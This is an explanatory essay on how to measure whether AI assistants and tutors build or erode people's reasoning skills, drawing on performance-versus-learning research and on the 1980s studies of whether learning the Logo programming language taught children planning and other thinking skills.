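# Measuring whether AI tutors and assistants build or erode human reasoning skills

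## What does it mean for a tool to build or erode reasoning?

People now routinely study and work with artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write, calculate and explain in ordinary language. General assistants such as ChatGPT will attempt almost any request. AI tutors run on the same kind of system, but their makers design them to teach, so a student who asks for a solution may get a hint instead. Researchers in education, psychology and medicine want to know how regular use of either affects people's own reasoning, meaning their ability to work through a problem, weigh an argument or spot a mistake without AI. Teachers asked a similar question about calculators, and from the 1970s enthusiasts for Logo, a programming language for children, hoped that learning to program would teach children to think.

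People who argue about AI and thinking are often talking about different things, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) attributes most of the apparent disagreement to this. Usage records show what people produce with AI, while experiments test what they can do later without it, and readers treat evidence about one as evidence about the other.

### Three measurements

Assisted performance is how well a person does a task while the tool is available, and unassisted performance is how well the same person does once the tool is gone. Learning here means a change that lasts and carries over to new problems, so measuring it requires an unassisted test weeks later on problems the person has never seen, rather than a test in the same hour.

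Take an invented case. Two hundred students sign up for a short course in probability. A random draw sends 100 of them to practise with an AI assistant, and the other 100 work on the same problems for the same number of hours with a textbook that contains worked solutions. Their average scores, out of 100, come out like this:

| | AI group | Textbook group | Gap in points | Gap in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
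| Test before the course, no aids | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Practice problems, with the AI or the book | 80 | 60 | +20 | +1.0 |
| Test the same afternoon, no aids | 57 | 59 | −2 | −0.1 |
| New problems six weeks later, no aids | 44 | 51 | −7 | −0.35 |

The last column gives the standardised effect size, which researchers write as *d* or, with a correction for small samples, *g*. It is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. Here the SD is 20 points on every test. Dividing by the SD puts results from different tests on one scale. If scores follow the usual bell curve, an effect of −0.35 means that the average student from the AI group would score at about the 36th percentile of the textbook group.

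A company that sells the assistant could truthfully advertise the result in the second row without knowing the result in the last. A researcher who tested everyone only that afternoon wouldn't know it either, and would probably conclude that the assistant made no difference.

### Performance and learning

Researchers found reversals like this one long before AI. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, review decades of experiments in which conditions that helped people during practice left them worse off later. They use "performance" for what an observer can measure during practice or just after it, and "learning" for the relatively permanent change that supports later use.

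A 1968 experiment in their review resembles the invented course. People learned to follow a target with a joystick, some while another person physically guided their movements. The guided learners did better in training and on tests soon afterwards. But six weeks later the unguided learners were ahead, and the guided ones did no better than people who had only watched. A 2007 experiment found the same pattern in mathematics. Students learned to calculate the volumes of four solids, either one solid at a time or in a random mix. Those who studied one solid at a time solved more problems during practice but fewer a week later.

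Sometimes an early advantage disappears over time but barely reverses. In a 1978 experiment, people who had repeatedly studied some material recalled 50% of it after five minutes, against 28% for people who had spent the time testing themselves. Two days later, the figures were 23% and 25%.

Psychologists use the term "desirable difficulties" for obstacles that make practice slower and more error-prone but help people retain more. The usual explanation is that people build a skill by recalling something, noticing that it is wrong and correcting it. Fan argues that an assistant that does these things by default would therefore remove the practice along with the annoyance. However, Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, points out that some difficulties, such as duplicated information and a badly designed interface, also take effort from a doctor but can be removed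 without any loss.

Most of the older experiments studied movements, word lists and short texts, and fewer studied mathematics or other problem solving. They give a good reason to look for the pattern in AI use, but they cannot show that it occurs there. They do bear directly on how far to trust people's own reports of learning. In a survey that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, 93% of students judged that studying in one block teaches more than spreading the study out, although hundreds of experiments have found the opposite. A user's feeling of having learned a lot from a chatbot deserves about as much trust as those students' judgments.

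### Effects with a tool and effects of it

Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, made a similar distinction for technology in general, between effects *with* a technology, which occur while person and machine work together, and effects *of* it, the "cognitive residue" the person keeps afterwards. Salomon's later essay *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* illustrates the difference with a pianist, who may play more rhythmically while a metronome ticks and may, separately, become a more rhythmic player. In the 1991 paper, both kinds of effect depend on the user's "mindful engagement", so the same tool could leave a residue in one person and none in another.

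If an AI assistant is always available, an employer may care only about what the person and the assistant can do together, not what the person can do alone. Salomon and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that intelligence belongs to the joint system of person and machine, and Perkins (1993) chose to concentrate on effects with technology, meaning how people perform while using it. The calculator is the usual precedent for not worrying about lost skills. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, accepts that calculators did not cause the feared collapse of mathematical competence, but thinks two conditions made them safe. Students learned the basics first, and the calculator did only a limited part of the work, so they still had to set up models and write proofs themselves. Generative AI will produce something plausible at every level, including wrong answers that a novice cannot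 recognise. Osano presents this as a reason why the calculator's history cannot settle the question, not as proof that AI does harm.

### Near and far transfer

The "new problems" in a test can differ slightly or greatly from the ones people practised. Transfer is the effect of learning one thing on doing another. In 1901 the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles until they were good at it, then tested them on other shapes. The improvement carried over only in part. They concluded that practice on one task helps with another when the two share elements, such as a fact, habit or method that both require.

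Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros (2018), in *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming*, describe how this common-elements account led to the modern distinction between near transfer, to similar tasks, and far transfer, to dissimilar ones. A student who has practised probability with dice and then applies it to cards shows near transfer. A student who goes on to catch a bad inference in a newspaper article shows much farther transfer. Scherer and colleagues acknowledge that these definitions are weak because similarity has no standard measure, so it is always worth looking at the test behind the label.

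Most claims about "reasoning" are claims of far transfer, including the hope for Logo and the fear that chatbots weaken thinking in general. The common-elements account gives some reason to doubt both. If gains from practice are narrow, losses from missed practice should be narrow too. A programmer who lets AI write the code should get worse at coding and at skills that share elements with it, but there is no obvious reason they would get worse at judging a political argument. This prediction comes from theory, and studies could overturn it.

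### Offloading, atrophy and skills that never form

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head to do mental work one would otherwise do oneself. Risko and Gilbert (2016) gave the practice this standard name in *Cognitive Offloading*. Examples include setting a phone reminder and tilting one's head to look at a crooked picture. In some experiments, reminders cut memory errors by a factor of ten or more, according to *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*. However, people remember less of what they have offloaded.

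People do worse when experimenters withdraw reliable reminders without warning. They may have stored less in the first place, but *Let it go*, a 2026 study of reminders, leaves open the possibility that they had tied their recall to the reminder or that the surprise disrupted them. The same uncertainty applies to any study that takes an AI away and tests people immediately. A delayed test that participants know they will take alone can partly resolve it.

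Offloading is a behaviour that does not necessarily cause harm. People fear two kinds of harm from it. Skill atrophy is the loss of an ability through disuse, which is a risk for an experienced radiologist. Failure to form a skill, a risk for a trainee, means never acquiring the ability because the tool did the work that would have taught it. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, call these "deskilling" and "upskilling inhibition". Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, call the second "never-skilling".

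Each risk needs a different kind of study. Detecting atrophy requires testing skilled people without the tool, both before they adopt it and after months of use, and following similar people who kept practising by hand. Detecting failure to form a skill requires randomly assigning beginners to learn with or without the tool, then testing them all without it. A trial on beginners cannot show atrophy because they don't yet have the skill. Greengrass adds another risk, "mis-skilling", in which a clinician absorbs the AI's errors into later reasoning. A test could miss this unless it included the kinds of cases the AI gets wrong.

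### Compared with what?

Whether the assistant in the invented course helped or harmed students depends on the comparison. The AI group rose from 35 points to 44. Suppose that students who took no course average 38 at six weeks, and that a class with a good teacher averages 56. The AI group is 6 points ahead of the students who took no course (an effect of +0.3), 7 behind the textbook group, and 12 behind the class with the teacher (an effect of −0.6). "AI helps students learn" and "AI harms learning" could both be honest headlines about the same 44 points. "AI erodes skill" would be literally wrong in every case, because the AI group's average rose. When "erodes" is shorthand for "leaves people worse off than they would have been with something else", readers can't check the claim unless the sentence names the alternative, whether that is no tool, another tool or a teacher.

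A benefit is easiest to show when the comparison group gets nothing. Students on any course get extra hours, attention and novelty, and these alone can raise scores. An active comparison group spends the same time on another worthwhile activity, which cancels much of that advantage. Scherer and colleagues found larger benefits from programming lessons in studies with untreated comparison groups than in studies with active ones.

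The groups also have to be similar at the start. If students choose whether to use the AI, those who do may be busier, weaker or more motivated than the rest, and a later difference between the groups may have existed before the study. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, including those nobody thought to measure.

Even after random assignment, participants' choices can bias the comparison. Suppose that 30 of the 100 students in the AI group never open the assistant, and that these are mostly strong students who average 54 on the final test. The other 70 average about 40. Comparing only these 70 with the textbook group gives a gap of about 11 points, while the full groups differ by 7. The extra 4 points come from dropping strong students from the AI group but keeping them in the textbook group. Analysis by assigned group avoids this by counting all students in their original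 groups, whether or not they used the assistant. The result then describes the effect of *offering* the tool, which may be weaker than the effect of using it.

Fan distinguishes the assigned condition, meaning which version of the AI, if any, the experimenter gives a participant, from the division of mental work, meaning which parts of the thinking the person did and which the AI did. The condition doesn't determine the division of work, since a student given hints may click through them without thinking, and a student given a finished answer may check it line by line. In the trials Fan reviews, experimenters randomised only the assigned condition, so claims about how people *use* AI rest on weaker evidence, even when they come from a good trial.

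Finally, a study needs enough people to have adequate statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect exists. If the true gap at six weeks is 0.35 SD, a trial with 100 students in each group has about a 70% chance of a statistically significant result, one that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. With 30 in each group, the probability is about 27%. A trial that small reaches significance only when the observed gap is at least about half an SD, so any such trial that detects the effect will overestimate its size. Small studies are common in this field. Fan cites a systematic review in which only 21% of 56 studies met minimum power requirements.

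### Why the answer matters

Schools and universities have a stake in this question because a grade is supposed to certify what the student can do. According to Osano, students and AI now produce work jointly, so good work is weaker evidence of the student's own ability.

People whose job is to check what AI produces also have a stake in this question, though a less obvious one. Some checks take little skill, such as substituting a solution back into an equation. Others, according to Osano's analysis, take nearly as much skill as doing the work, such as judging whether a model's assumptions fit the situation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes the resulting dilemma that using AI may undermine the expertise needed to oversee it.

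*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes how this could happen without anyone being careless. In a calculation with assumed values, a better automated checker raises the share of errors an organisation catches from 86.8% to 99.3%. Human practice then adds little, so the organisation stops paying for it. When the checker first fails, the organisation catches 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for one that had the weaker checker and kept its staff in practice. These are model outputs, and no one has observed them in a workplace.

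Regulators in some industries already require people to keep their skills in practice. In the United States, an airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in that type of aircraft in the past 90 days to serve, and a nuclear reactor operator must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. As Gan and Gan note, the Act does not specify how those people should keep their competence once the AI does the routine work.

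## Did learning Logo teach children to plan?

Seymour Papert, a professor of mathematics and education at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began developing Logo for primary schools with colleagues in the late 1960s. Euchner (1983) reported in *Seymour Papert's 'Microworld'*, a profile for an education newspaper, that Papert and his followers saw Logo as the possible centrepiece of a much wider movement in education.

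Logo's best-known feature is the turtle, a marker that draws a line as it moves across the screen. The command `fd 1` moves it one step forward and `rt 1` turns it one degree to the right, so `repeat 360 [fd 1 rt 1]` draws a circle. Papert (1987), in *Computer Criticism vs. Technocentric Thinking*, describes how people find this command by "playing turtle", or acting out the turtle's movements with their bodies. A child who then replaces the number after `fd` with a named quantity, `:stepsize`, can draw circles of many sizes. The child has now used a variable, perhaps before meeting one in a mathematics lesson.

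Logo spread quickly. The company that sold it said that between 200,000 and 250,000 children were using it at school or at home by late 1983 (Euchner, 1983, *Debate Grows on LOGO's Effect on Thinking Skills*).

### What its supporters expected

In *Mindstorms* (1980), Papert expected children to absorb "powerful ideas" from programming, such as variables and recursion (a procedure that calls itself), through "learning without curriculum", meaning without deliberate or organised teaching. Pea and Kurland (1984), in *On the Cognitive Effects of Learning Computer Programming*, picked out one of the book's most dramatic claims, about why children develop some reasoning skills years after others. Children usually grasp at about seven that rearranging a set of objects doesn't change their number, but only at about twelve can they list every possible pairing of a set of coloured beads. Papert thought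 this gap of five years or more could be due to most children lacking the kind of mathematical experience Logo offers.

Wallace Feurzeig, who had written about Logo with Papert since 1969, gave a fuller list with two colleagues in 1981. They expected programming to bring about seven changes in how people think:

1. They reason rigorously, express themselves precisely and make assumptions explicit.
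2. They understand general concepts such as procedure, variable and function.
3. They get better at methods that help with any problem, such as planning, splitting a problem into parts and finding a related one.
4. They treat finding and fixing errors ("debugging") as a constructive activity that they can plan.
5. They build solutions to large problems out of small procedures.
6. They become more aware of how they solve problems, and better able to talk about it.
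7. They recognise that there is rarely one best way to do something, only ways with different costs and benefits.

Nearly everything on this list is far transfer. Feurzeig and colleagues wrote about teaching the concepts behind programming, while Papert expected children to discover them.

In *Logo Programming and the Development of Planning Skills* (1984), Roy Pea and Midian Kurland, psychologists at the Bank Street College of Education in New York, distinguished the claim that programming *can* discipline thinking from the claim that it *will*. They thought enthusiasts were confusing the two. They found the first claim very plausible, especially if teachers used programming to teach thinking skills explicitly, though they said nobody had yet run that experiment. The second is much stronger, because it predicts that children will become better thinkers through their own exploration, with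 little instruction. Schools were acting on this stronger claim, and Pea and Kurland had met teachers who talked excitedly of leaving children to use Logo in "stand-alone" corners of the classroom.

### The Bank Street experiments

Pea and Kurland tested the "will" claim on planning, one of the skills on Feurzeig's list. They ran both studies at the same private school in Manhattan.

In the first study, a class of 8- and 9-year-olds and a class of 11- and 12-year-olds learned Logo during the 1981–82 school year. Each class had six computers. The teachers had extensive training in Logo, but after some simple instruction in the first weeks they mostly answered questions and let children choose their own projects, as Papert recommended. Each child programmed for an average of about 30 hours over the year, according to logs kept beside the computers. Pea and Kurland tested 32 children in two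 sessions four months apart. Eight came from each Logo class, and eight of each age came from other classes in the school.

Each child sat in front of a transparent map of an imaginary classroom and planned how one person could do six chores by the shortest route. The chores included watering plants, washing blackboards, washing tables and pushing in 17 chairs. The child traced the route with a pointer while thinking aloud. The experimenter kept asking for a shorter plan until the child could not improve on the last one. A child who washes all the tables and then comes back for all the chairs walks around the room twice. To do better, the child has to break up the chores and regroup their parts by location, which is at least loosely like splitting a program into procedures.

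The main measure was a route-efficiency score:

score = 100 − 100 × (length of the child's route − length of the shortest route) / length of the shortest route

If the shortest route is 50 metres, a child who plans a 60-metre route scores 80, and a child who plans a 100-metre route scores 0. Scores could slightly exceed 100 because Pea and Kurland had to estimate the extra distance for chores that a child forgot.

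Older children planned better than younger ones, last plans were better than first plans, and the average score rose from 65 to 80 between sessions. But Pea and Kurland found no significant difference between the Logo children and the others. They also classified what each child said while thinking aloud, to see how the children planned. About 96% of the planning decisions concerned specific actions and about 2% concerned how to go about planning. Logo made no significant difference to how the children planned either.

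The chores task may have been too unlike programming, so for the second study, a year later, Pea and Kurland built a computer version in which children directed a one-armed robot with commands such as "walk to the shelf" and "pick up the sponge". The program rejected impossible moves with an error message, much as Logo would. After each of three plans, the children learned how long the robot would take, and half of them also watched the plan run step by step and got a printout. The two teachers had decided to teach Logo more actively, with group lessons and, for the older class, set assignments. Thirty-two children took the original chores test early in the year. Six months later, these children and 32 others took the robot test.

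Pea and Kurland predicted that programmers would produce faster plans, make more use of the feedback, do more of their thinking early in the first plan, and improve a plan by refining it instead of starting again. They found none of these differences. The best possible plan took the robot 900 seconds. The published subgroup averages work out to 1,201 seconds per plan, across the three plans, for both the Logo children and the comparison children. Both groups had plenty of room to do better, since adults who had never programmed averaged 979 seconds on their third plan.

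### What the experiments could have detected

"No significant difference" covers both a study that rules out a useful effect and a study too small to see one. For two equal groups, the effect that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

*d* ≈ (2.58 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*)

where *n* is the number of children in each group. The 0.84 comes from the 80%, and the 2.58 comes from the significance threshold. Pea and Kurland used a threshold of .01 instead of the usual .05. That is a sensible precaution for researchers who make dozens of comparisons, but it makes real effects harder to see. With 16 children a side, the formula gives 1.2 SD, or about 1.3 after a correction for small samples. With the 32 a side in the second study, it is about 0.9. Both are enormous effects for 30 hours of anything. Had Logo improved planning by 0.4 SD, which most schools would be very pleased with, the first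 study would have had about a 7% chance of detecting it and the second about 15%.

The first study's scores are also less flat than the conclusion suggests. These are the average scores for each child's last plan:

| | First session | Four months later | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, Logo | 70.1 | 86.4 | +16.3 |
| Younger, comparison | 46.8 | 67.4 | +20.6 |
| Older, Logo | 96.2 | 107.3 | +11.1 |
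| Older, comparison | 80.5 | 100.0 | +19.5 |

The Logo children led every time. With the two ages combined, their lead on the last plan was about 0.8 SD at each session. That would have passed the .05 threshold, so a reader who saw only the second session's results might conclude that Logo worked.

The Logo children's lead is probably not good evidence that Logo taught planning, because it was already there at the first session and the comparison children gained more afterwards. (The older groups' gains mean little, since both ended at or above the score for a perfect plan.) But Pea and Kurland held the first session after the children had used Logo for about two months, so it was not a true baseline. They also chose the Logo children partly because these had spent a lot of that time programming. The early lead could therefore be a quick benefit of Logo, or children who are drawn to a computer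 could already be better planners. Pea and Kurland checked that the groups had similar scores on a memory test and a block-design puzzle, but neither test correlated significantly with route efficiency, so similar scores don't establish that the groups were equally good at planning.

The second study suggests that selection is the better explanation of the lead in the first. Pea and Kurland picked children at random from the Logo and comparison classes, and tested them before the Logo teaching began. The younger groups' last plans scored 68.1 and 68.2, and the older groups' 78.6 and 80.0. If two months of Logo could produce a lead of 0.8 SD, then six months with the same teachers and more instruction should have produced a visible lead on the robot test, but the gap was zero.

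Even so, the gap of zero is only an estimate. With 32 children in each group, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about −0.5 to +0.5 SD. The true interval is somewhat wider, because all the Logo children of a given age shared a classroom and a teacher, so their results were not independent. Nobody assigned classes to Logo at random either, so an unusually good or bad teacher could have hidden an effect or created one. The second study is decent evidence against a large effect of Logo on planning, but little evidence for or against a small one. The first study adds less evidence than its reputation suggests.

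### How much programming had they learned?

Children can hardly transfer skills they haven't learned. In another Bank Street project, described by Euchner in the December 1983 report, 50 children of the same ages took a Logo test after 25 to 29 hours of programming. They averaged 34 points out of 100, and only three scored above 75. Even among the best programmers in each class, few could explain instructions they had used in their own programs. A child can make the turtle draw attractive pictures by trial and error, or by copying a friend's code, without understanding why the code produces them.

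Pea and Kurland considered three reasons why Logo might not have improved planning. The language might be poorly suited to teaching it, discovery learning might teach too little, or the children might have needed more time. Their data could not distinguish between these explanations, but they thought discovery learning was the most likely problem. In their view, Papert had told teachers not to teach but had not told them what to do instead.

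Two years later, Kurland, Pea and colleagues (1986) studied students with much more experience. *A study of the development of programming ability and thinking skills* followed 15 high-school students through a second year of programming. The class met for 40 minutes every school day with an excellent teacher and covered six languages, including nine weeks of Logo. For comparison, the researchers recruited 13 students who had stopped after one year and 16 who had never programmed, matched for grades and mathematics background.

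At the end of the year, the programmers did no better on reasoning with complicated rules, correcting faulty driving directions or algebra with variables. They also did no better on a version of the robot task, which only they and the students who had never programmed took. The groups were even smaller than those in the Bank Street studies, and a comparison of 15 students with 16 has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 1 SD or larger, even at the .05 threshold. On part of a reasoning puzzle, the programmers began the year with 19 points out of 60, against 32 and 29 for the other groups, but were level with them on a similar puzzle at the end. The starting difference was not significant, and low scorers tend to drift back towards the average, so this is at most a hint that programming helped. Still, the study did not show that programming has no effect on reasoning.

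The programmers did have an advantage on the one test that Kurland and colleagues had designed to resemble programming. Students had to write a procedure for a counting task using a fixed set of operations. Ten of 14 programmers used a counter, compared with 3 of 13 students with one year of programming and 2 of 15 with none. Seven programmers and one student from the other two groups wrote procedures with only a few flaws. But only one programmer's procedure worked, compared with two in each of the other groups. The programmers seem to have transferred particular devices, such as counters and stopping rules, which fits the common-elements account of transfer.

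Kurland and colleagues also tested the students' programming directly and found that they knew little. The students averaged 53% on the final Logo test. Five could follow the order in which a short program carried out its steps, and none could follow the harder kind of recursion. Students who were good at programming also tended to be good at reasoning, but most of that relationship already appeared in tests from the start of the year, before the second course could have caused it. Kurland and colleagues concluded that courses like this one were unlikely to produce far transfer, and that the question would remain open until someone studied students who had mastered programming.

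### A positive result from younger children

A small trial at Kent State University in Ohio had different results. Clements and Gullo (1984), in *Effects of computer programming on young children's cognition*, randomly assigned first-grade children to 12 weeks of either programming or computer-assisted instruction, in which a program presents lessons and exercises. The programming group did better on measures of reflectivity (pausing to think before answering), divergent thinking (producing many different ideas), noticing when they had not understood something, and describing directions. The two groups did not differ on measures of general cognitive development.

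Clements and Gullo's study was better designed than Bank Street's because they assigned children at random and their comparison group also used computers for the 12 weeks. But a small trial that measures many outcomes will often find an effect by chance. If a programme has no effect and researchers run ten independent tests at the .05 threshold, the chance of at least one positive result is about 40%. Several positive results in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, although tests taken by the same few children are not independent.

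The results also differ in how closely they relate to Logo. To steer a turtle, a child has to give exact directions and notice when they are incomplete, so better directions are near transfer, and noticing a gap in one's understanding may not be much further away. The gain in divergent thinking is more surprising and needs replication more. Clements and Gullo did not test planning, so their results don't contradict Bank Street's. Logo could make six-year-olds more careful with directions without making ten-year-olds better at organising chores.

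### Papert's reply

Papert (1984) objected to the whole line of research. In *New Theories for New Learnings*, a talk to school psychologists that April, he called questions about "the effect" of the computer on children's development "totally meaningless", and used Pea and Kurland's work as his example. He set out the argument fully in his 1987 essay, which named the mistake "technocentrism". By this he meant treating a computer or Logo as something that acts on children directly, when people and their culture matter more.

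The essay mainly criticizes what Papert calls the "treatment model", in which researchers give one group Logo, keep everything else constant and compare test scores. He accepted that this can work for drugs, and even for Logo when the result is positive, but he thought negative results were much riskier. A fertility drug would look useless if researchers gave it to hospital patients and counted births. Similarly, if Papert tried and failed to build an igloo in Boston in midsummer, people would learn something about him but nothing about igloos.

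Seymour Papert contrasted two schools to show that the treatment model can yield an average "effect of Logo" that describes neither classroom. In one, a science teacher named George Franz had students build clocks out of whatever they liked. Some used sand, some used pendulums, and some wrote Logo programs. This led the class into questions about calibration. In the other, students worked through a fixed sequence of Logo commands. They sat with their backs to the teacher so that they had to turn away from their screens when called.

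Papert also thought planning was the wrong thing to measure. Pea and Kurland had assumed that programming exercises planning, but many of the children Papert had watched worked by intuition and were happy to be free of the planned style required at school. Pea and Kurland acknowledged that people often write Logo with little or no planning. If the children were not practising planning, no theory of transfer gives much reason to expect their plans to improve.

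Papert is largely right on these points. The Bank Street results concern one school's way of using Logo and one skill, so they don't support a headline such as "Logo doesn't work". A null result is also hard to interpret unless researchers know whether the necessary conditions were in place, and the low scores on the Logo tests suggest that an important one was missing.

But the igloo comparison is unfair to the experiment. Bank Street's teachers had thorough training, far more computers than most schools and a commitment to the approach in *Mindstorms*. If Logo needed more than that to improve thinking, the thousands of ordinary classrooms that had adopted it needed more too, and their teachers needed to know. Papert also applies his standards unevenly in the essay. He praises the Kent State trial as careful and orthodox, although it used the same treatment model. He notes that its broad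 set of tests gave it a much higher chance of a positive result, but doesn't mention that part of that increase comes from a higher chance of a false positive.

Papert's deeper argument was that the factors in a classroom work together, so nobody can isolate the computers' contribution by holding the rest constant. That may be so, but an experiment doesn't have to isolate it. Researchers could randomly assign some schools to the whole package of computers, teachers' workshops and projects, and others to an equally ambitious programme without Logo. They would test the fertility drug the same way, on couples who are trying to conceive. Papert instead offered weaker evidence. The Computer School in New York, where Franz taught, had better reading scores and attendance than schools with similar pupils. He readily admitted that enthusiastic teachers and attention from visitors contributed to this,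 so the comparison cannot show what Logo added.

Pea replied later in 1987, in the same journal, with *The aims of software criticism*. The Bank Street group's earlier work already contained much of the case against the charge of technocentrism. In a 1985 chapter, Pea, Kurland and Jan Hawkins explained why they had studied Logo in ordinary classrooms, and they documented how teachers and children shaped its use there. In its 1984 report on planning, the group attributed its results more to the lack of teaching than to the software, and concluded that learning problem-solving skills was "a deeply social affair", so it probably did not think of Logo as a drug. But the group did not vary the teaching, so its preferred explanation remained a conjecture, as did Papert's.

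The two sides also disagreed about what Papert had promised. Beynon, in *Mindstorms Revisited*, quotes a passage from *Mindstorms* in which Papert calls existing Logo environments "too primitive" to be his actual proposal. Papert (2000), in *What's the big idea?*, wrote that it had never occurred to him that anyone would think programming in itself changes how children learn. He had meant that programming could carry powerful ideas, which children would then use elsewhere. *Mindstorms* does contain that more careful claim, but it also contains the five-year gap and the praise of learning without organised teaching, so readers had some basis in the text for the "will" claim.

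By 1997, little disagreement remained about the Bank Street results themselves. In T.H.E. Journal's *Educational Computing* (1997), Papert compared his early critics to people who dismissed the Wright brothers' first flight because it was so short. But he thought the right conclusion from the early studies was that adding a single idea to an otherwise unchanged school would not transform it. Pea and Kurland had concluded in 1984 that no programming language could teach advanced thinking without guidance from a teacher. Neither position supports the claim that programming will discipline thinking by itself. The teaching experiments that followed addressed whether it can do so when someone teaches for transfer.

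## What did later studies show about transfer from programming?

In the 1980s Sharon Carver and David Klahr, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, studied debugging, the skill children need when the turtle draws the wrong thing. It was on Feurzeig's list of expected benefits. They first followed students in two ordinary Logo courses and found that the students did not discover effective ways of debugging for themselves.

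They then broke the skill into steps. A good debugger compares what the program did with what it should have done, describes the difference, works out what kind of error would produce it, and uses the program's structure to decide where to look. If a child's program draws a house with the roof lying on its side, but the walls and the shape of the roof are right, the error is probably a wrong turn just before the roof. A child who reasons this way can check one or two commands instead of rereading the whole program or starting again.

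In a 1988 study, Carver taught these steps explicitly. According to *Kognitive Effekte computergestützten Lernens*, a review of Logo research by De Corte, Verschaffel and Schrooten (1992), pupils in grades 3 to 6 had about 50 hours of lessons. One group learned graphics first and then lists, which Logo uses to handle words and sentences. The other group learned lists first. The pupils learned to debug, and they could use the skill on written instructions unrelated to programming, such as directions that lead to the wrong place.

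Written directions resemble a program because someone follows the steps in order and a wrong outcome reveals an error in them. Finding that error is much nearer transfer than planning chores around a classroom. De Corte and colleagues also list no comparison group without the debugging lessons, so some of the improvement could come from taking similar tests more than once.

Later research supports the basic finding that teachers can teach debugging. Sun, Yang and Becker, in *Debugging in Computational Thinking*, pooled studies of debugging lessons and found a significant average benefit for debugging skills. This finding doesn't establish whether those skills help outside programming.

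### Two routes to transfer

In *Rocky Roads to Transfer*, Salomon and Perkins describe two ways a skill can transfer to a new situation. Low-road transfer comes from long and varied practice, which makes the skill automatic in situations that resemble the old ones. Someone who has driven several cars, for example, can drive a hired van with little thought. High-road transfer takes a deliberate effort to identify the general idea behind a method and look for other places to use it. A child who has built a drawing from small procedures might decide to split up an essay in the same way.

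Salomon and Perkins applied this theory to programming in 1987, and it fits the early disappointing results well. Thirty hours of programming a turtle is too little practice for low-road transfer, and most of it is practice at one kind of task. High-road transfer was possible in principle, but in a discovery classroom nobody asked the children to put their methods into general terms.

Defenders of a theory like this can also explain away any failure by saying afterwards that the practice was too narrow or the thinking too shallow. To test the theory, researchers have to state the conditions for transfer in advance and check that the study met them.

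De Corte and colleagues did this with three sixth-grade classes of 24 children. Two classes learned Logo for one afternoon a week over a year, about 60 hours in all, and the third did not learn it. The Logo classes were taught a fixed strategy in which they first planned on paper, drawing the picture, splitting it into parts in a tree diagram and marking each part's lengths and angles. Then they wrote and tested the program one part at a time. One of the two classes also learned to apply the strategy to arithmetic problems, such as finding the cost of a new carpet, including three hours of a craftsman's time.

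Before testing for transfer, the researchers confirmed that both Logo classes understood the language and that most children had mastered the strategy. On tests outside Logo, these classes did better than the third class at debugging, splitting up problems and drawing or diagramming them. The advantage showed mainly on tasks fairly similar to the lessons. The class with extra arithmetic lessons did no better than the other Logo class, but its children had not properly learned to use the strategy on arithmetic, so the study couldn't show whether such lessons help.

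Planning did not transfer, although half of the strategy consisted of planning. De Corte and colleagues suggest that the lessons focused on one particular planning sheet and taught too little about planning in general. Clements (1990) found a similar gap in a trial with eight-year-olds. Logo improved several parts of problem solving, such as monitoring one's own solution, but not choosing and combining steps. Clements's 1992 review of a series of such studies also reports a smaller effect on planning than on other kinds of mental control. So the Bank Street researchers may have picked one of the harder skills to transfer, and better teaching did not clearly make it transfer.

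### Was it Logo or the teaching?

Most of these experiments gave one group Logo and good teaching and gave the other group neither, so they cannot show which of the two mattered. A 1989 trial by Karen Swan, which De Corte and colleagues describe, separated them. Swan took 100 pupils in grades 4 to 6 who already had at least 30 hours of Logo and assigned them at random to three groups:

- One group received lessons in five problem-solving strategies, such as working forward from what is given, and practised them in Logo.
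- Another received the same lessons and practised by cutting out and pasting paper shapes.
- The last worked on Logo projects with no lessons in problem solving.

All three groups worked in pairs, with a teacher present, for 15 hours. They took tests before and after, with one problem from outside Logo for each strategy. The pupils who had both the lessons and Logo improved most, though the result was less clear for the strategy of looking at a problem in a different way. The paper group did no better than the group that explored Logo on its own.

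Swan's result counts against both camps. Pupils who were taught with Logo did better than those who used Logo without teaching (the discovery group), as Pea and Kurland had suspected. But they also did better than pupils who got the same teaching with paper and scissors, so the computer contributed something. The paper and discovery groups tied, but each group had only about 33 pupils, so this is weak evidence that the two approaches are equally good.

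De Corte and colleagues selected their examples from studies that had found transfer, so the examples show that transfer from programming can happen, but not how often it does or how large it usually is.

### Pooling the studies

In 1991 Liao and Bright published a meta-analysis of 65 studies of programming and thinking skills. A meta-analysis averages the standardised effects from many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Across 432 effects, they found an average benefit of *d* = 0.41, enough to move a child from the middle of a comparison group to about the 66th percentile. Liao's 2000 update covered 22 newer studies and found an average of 0.76, but it included studies with no comparison group.

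The largest synthesis is the one by Scherer and colleagues, which covers 105 studies, 539 effects and 9,139 participants. They found an average of *g* = 0.75 for near transfer and 0.47 for far transfer. By near transfer they mean better programming, which most people would simply call learning what the course taught. The far-transfer figure covers everything else, and it varies a good deal by skill:

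| Skill tested | Average effect (*g*) | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Creative thinking | 0.73 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 0.57 | 36 |
| Monitoring one's own thinking | 0.44 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0.37 | 59 |
| Spatial skills | 0.37 | 19 |
| Achievement in other school subjects | 0.28 | 6 |
| Reading and writing | −0.02 | 9 |

Parts of this table fit the common-elements account, since programming shares variables and procedures with mathematics but very little with reading. Creative thinking fits less well. Liao's update ranked it lowest of any skill, with an effect of −0.13, and the next synthesis ranked it highest, so neither estimate is very reliable.

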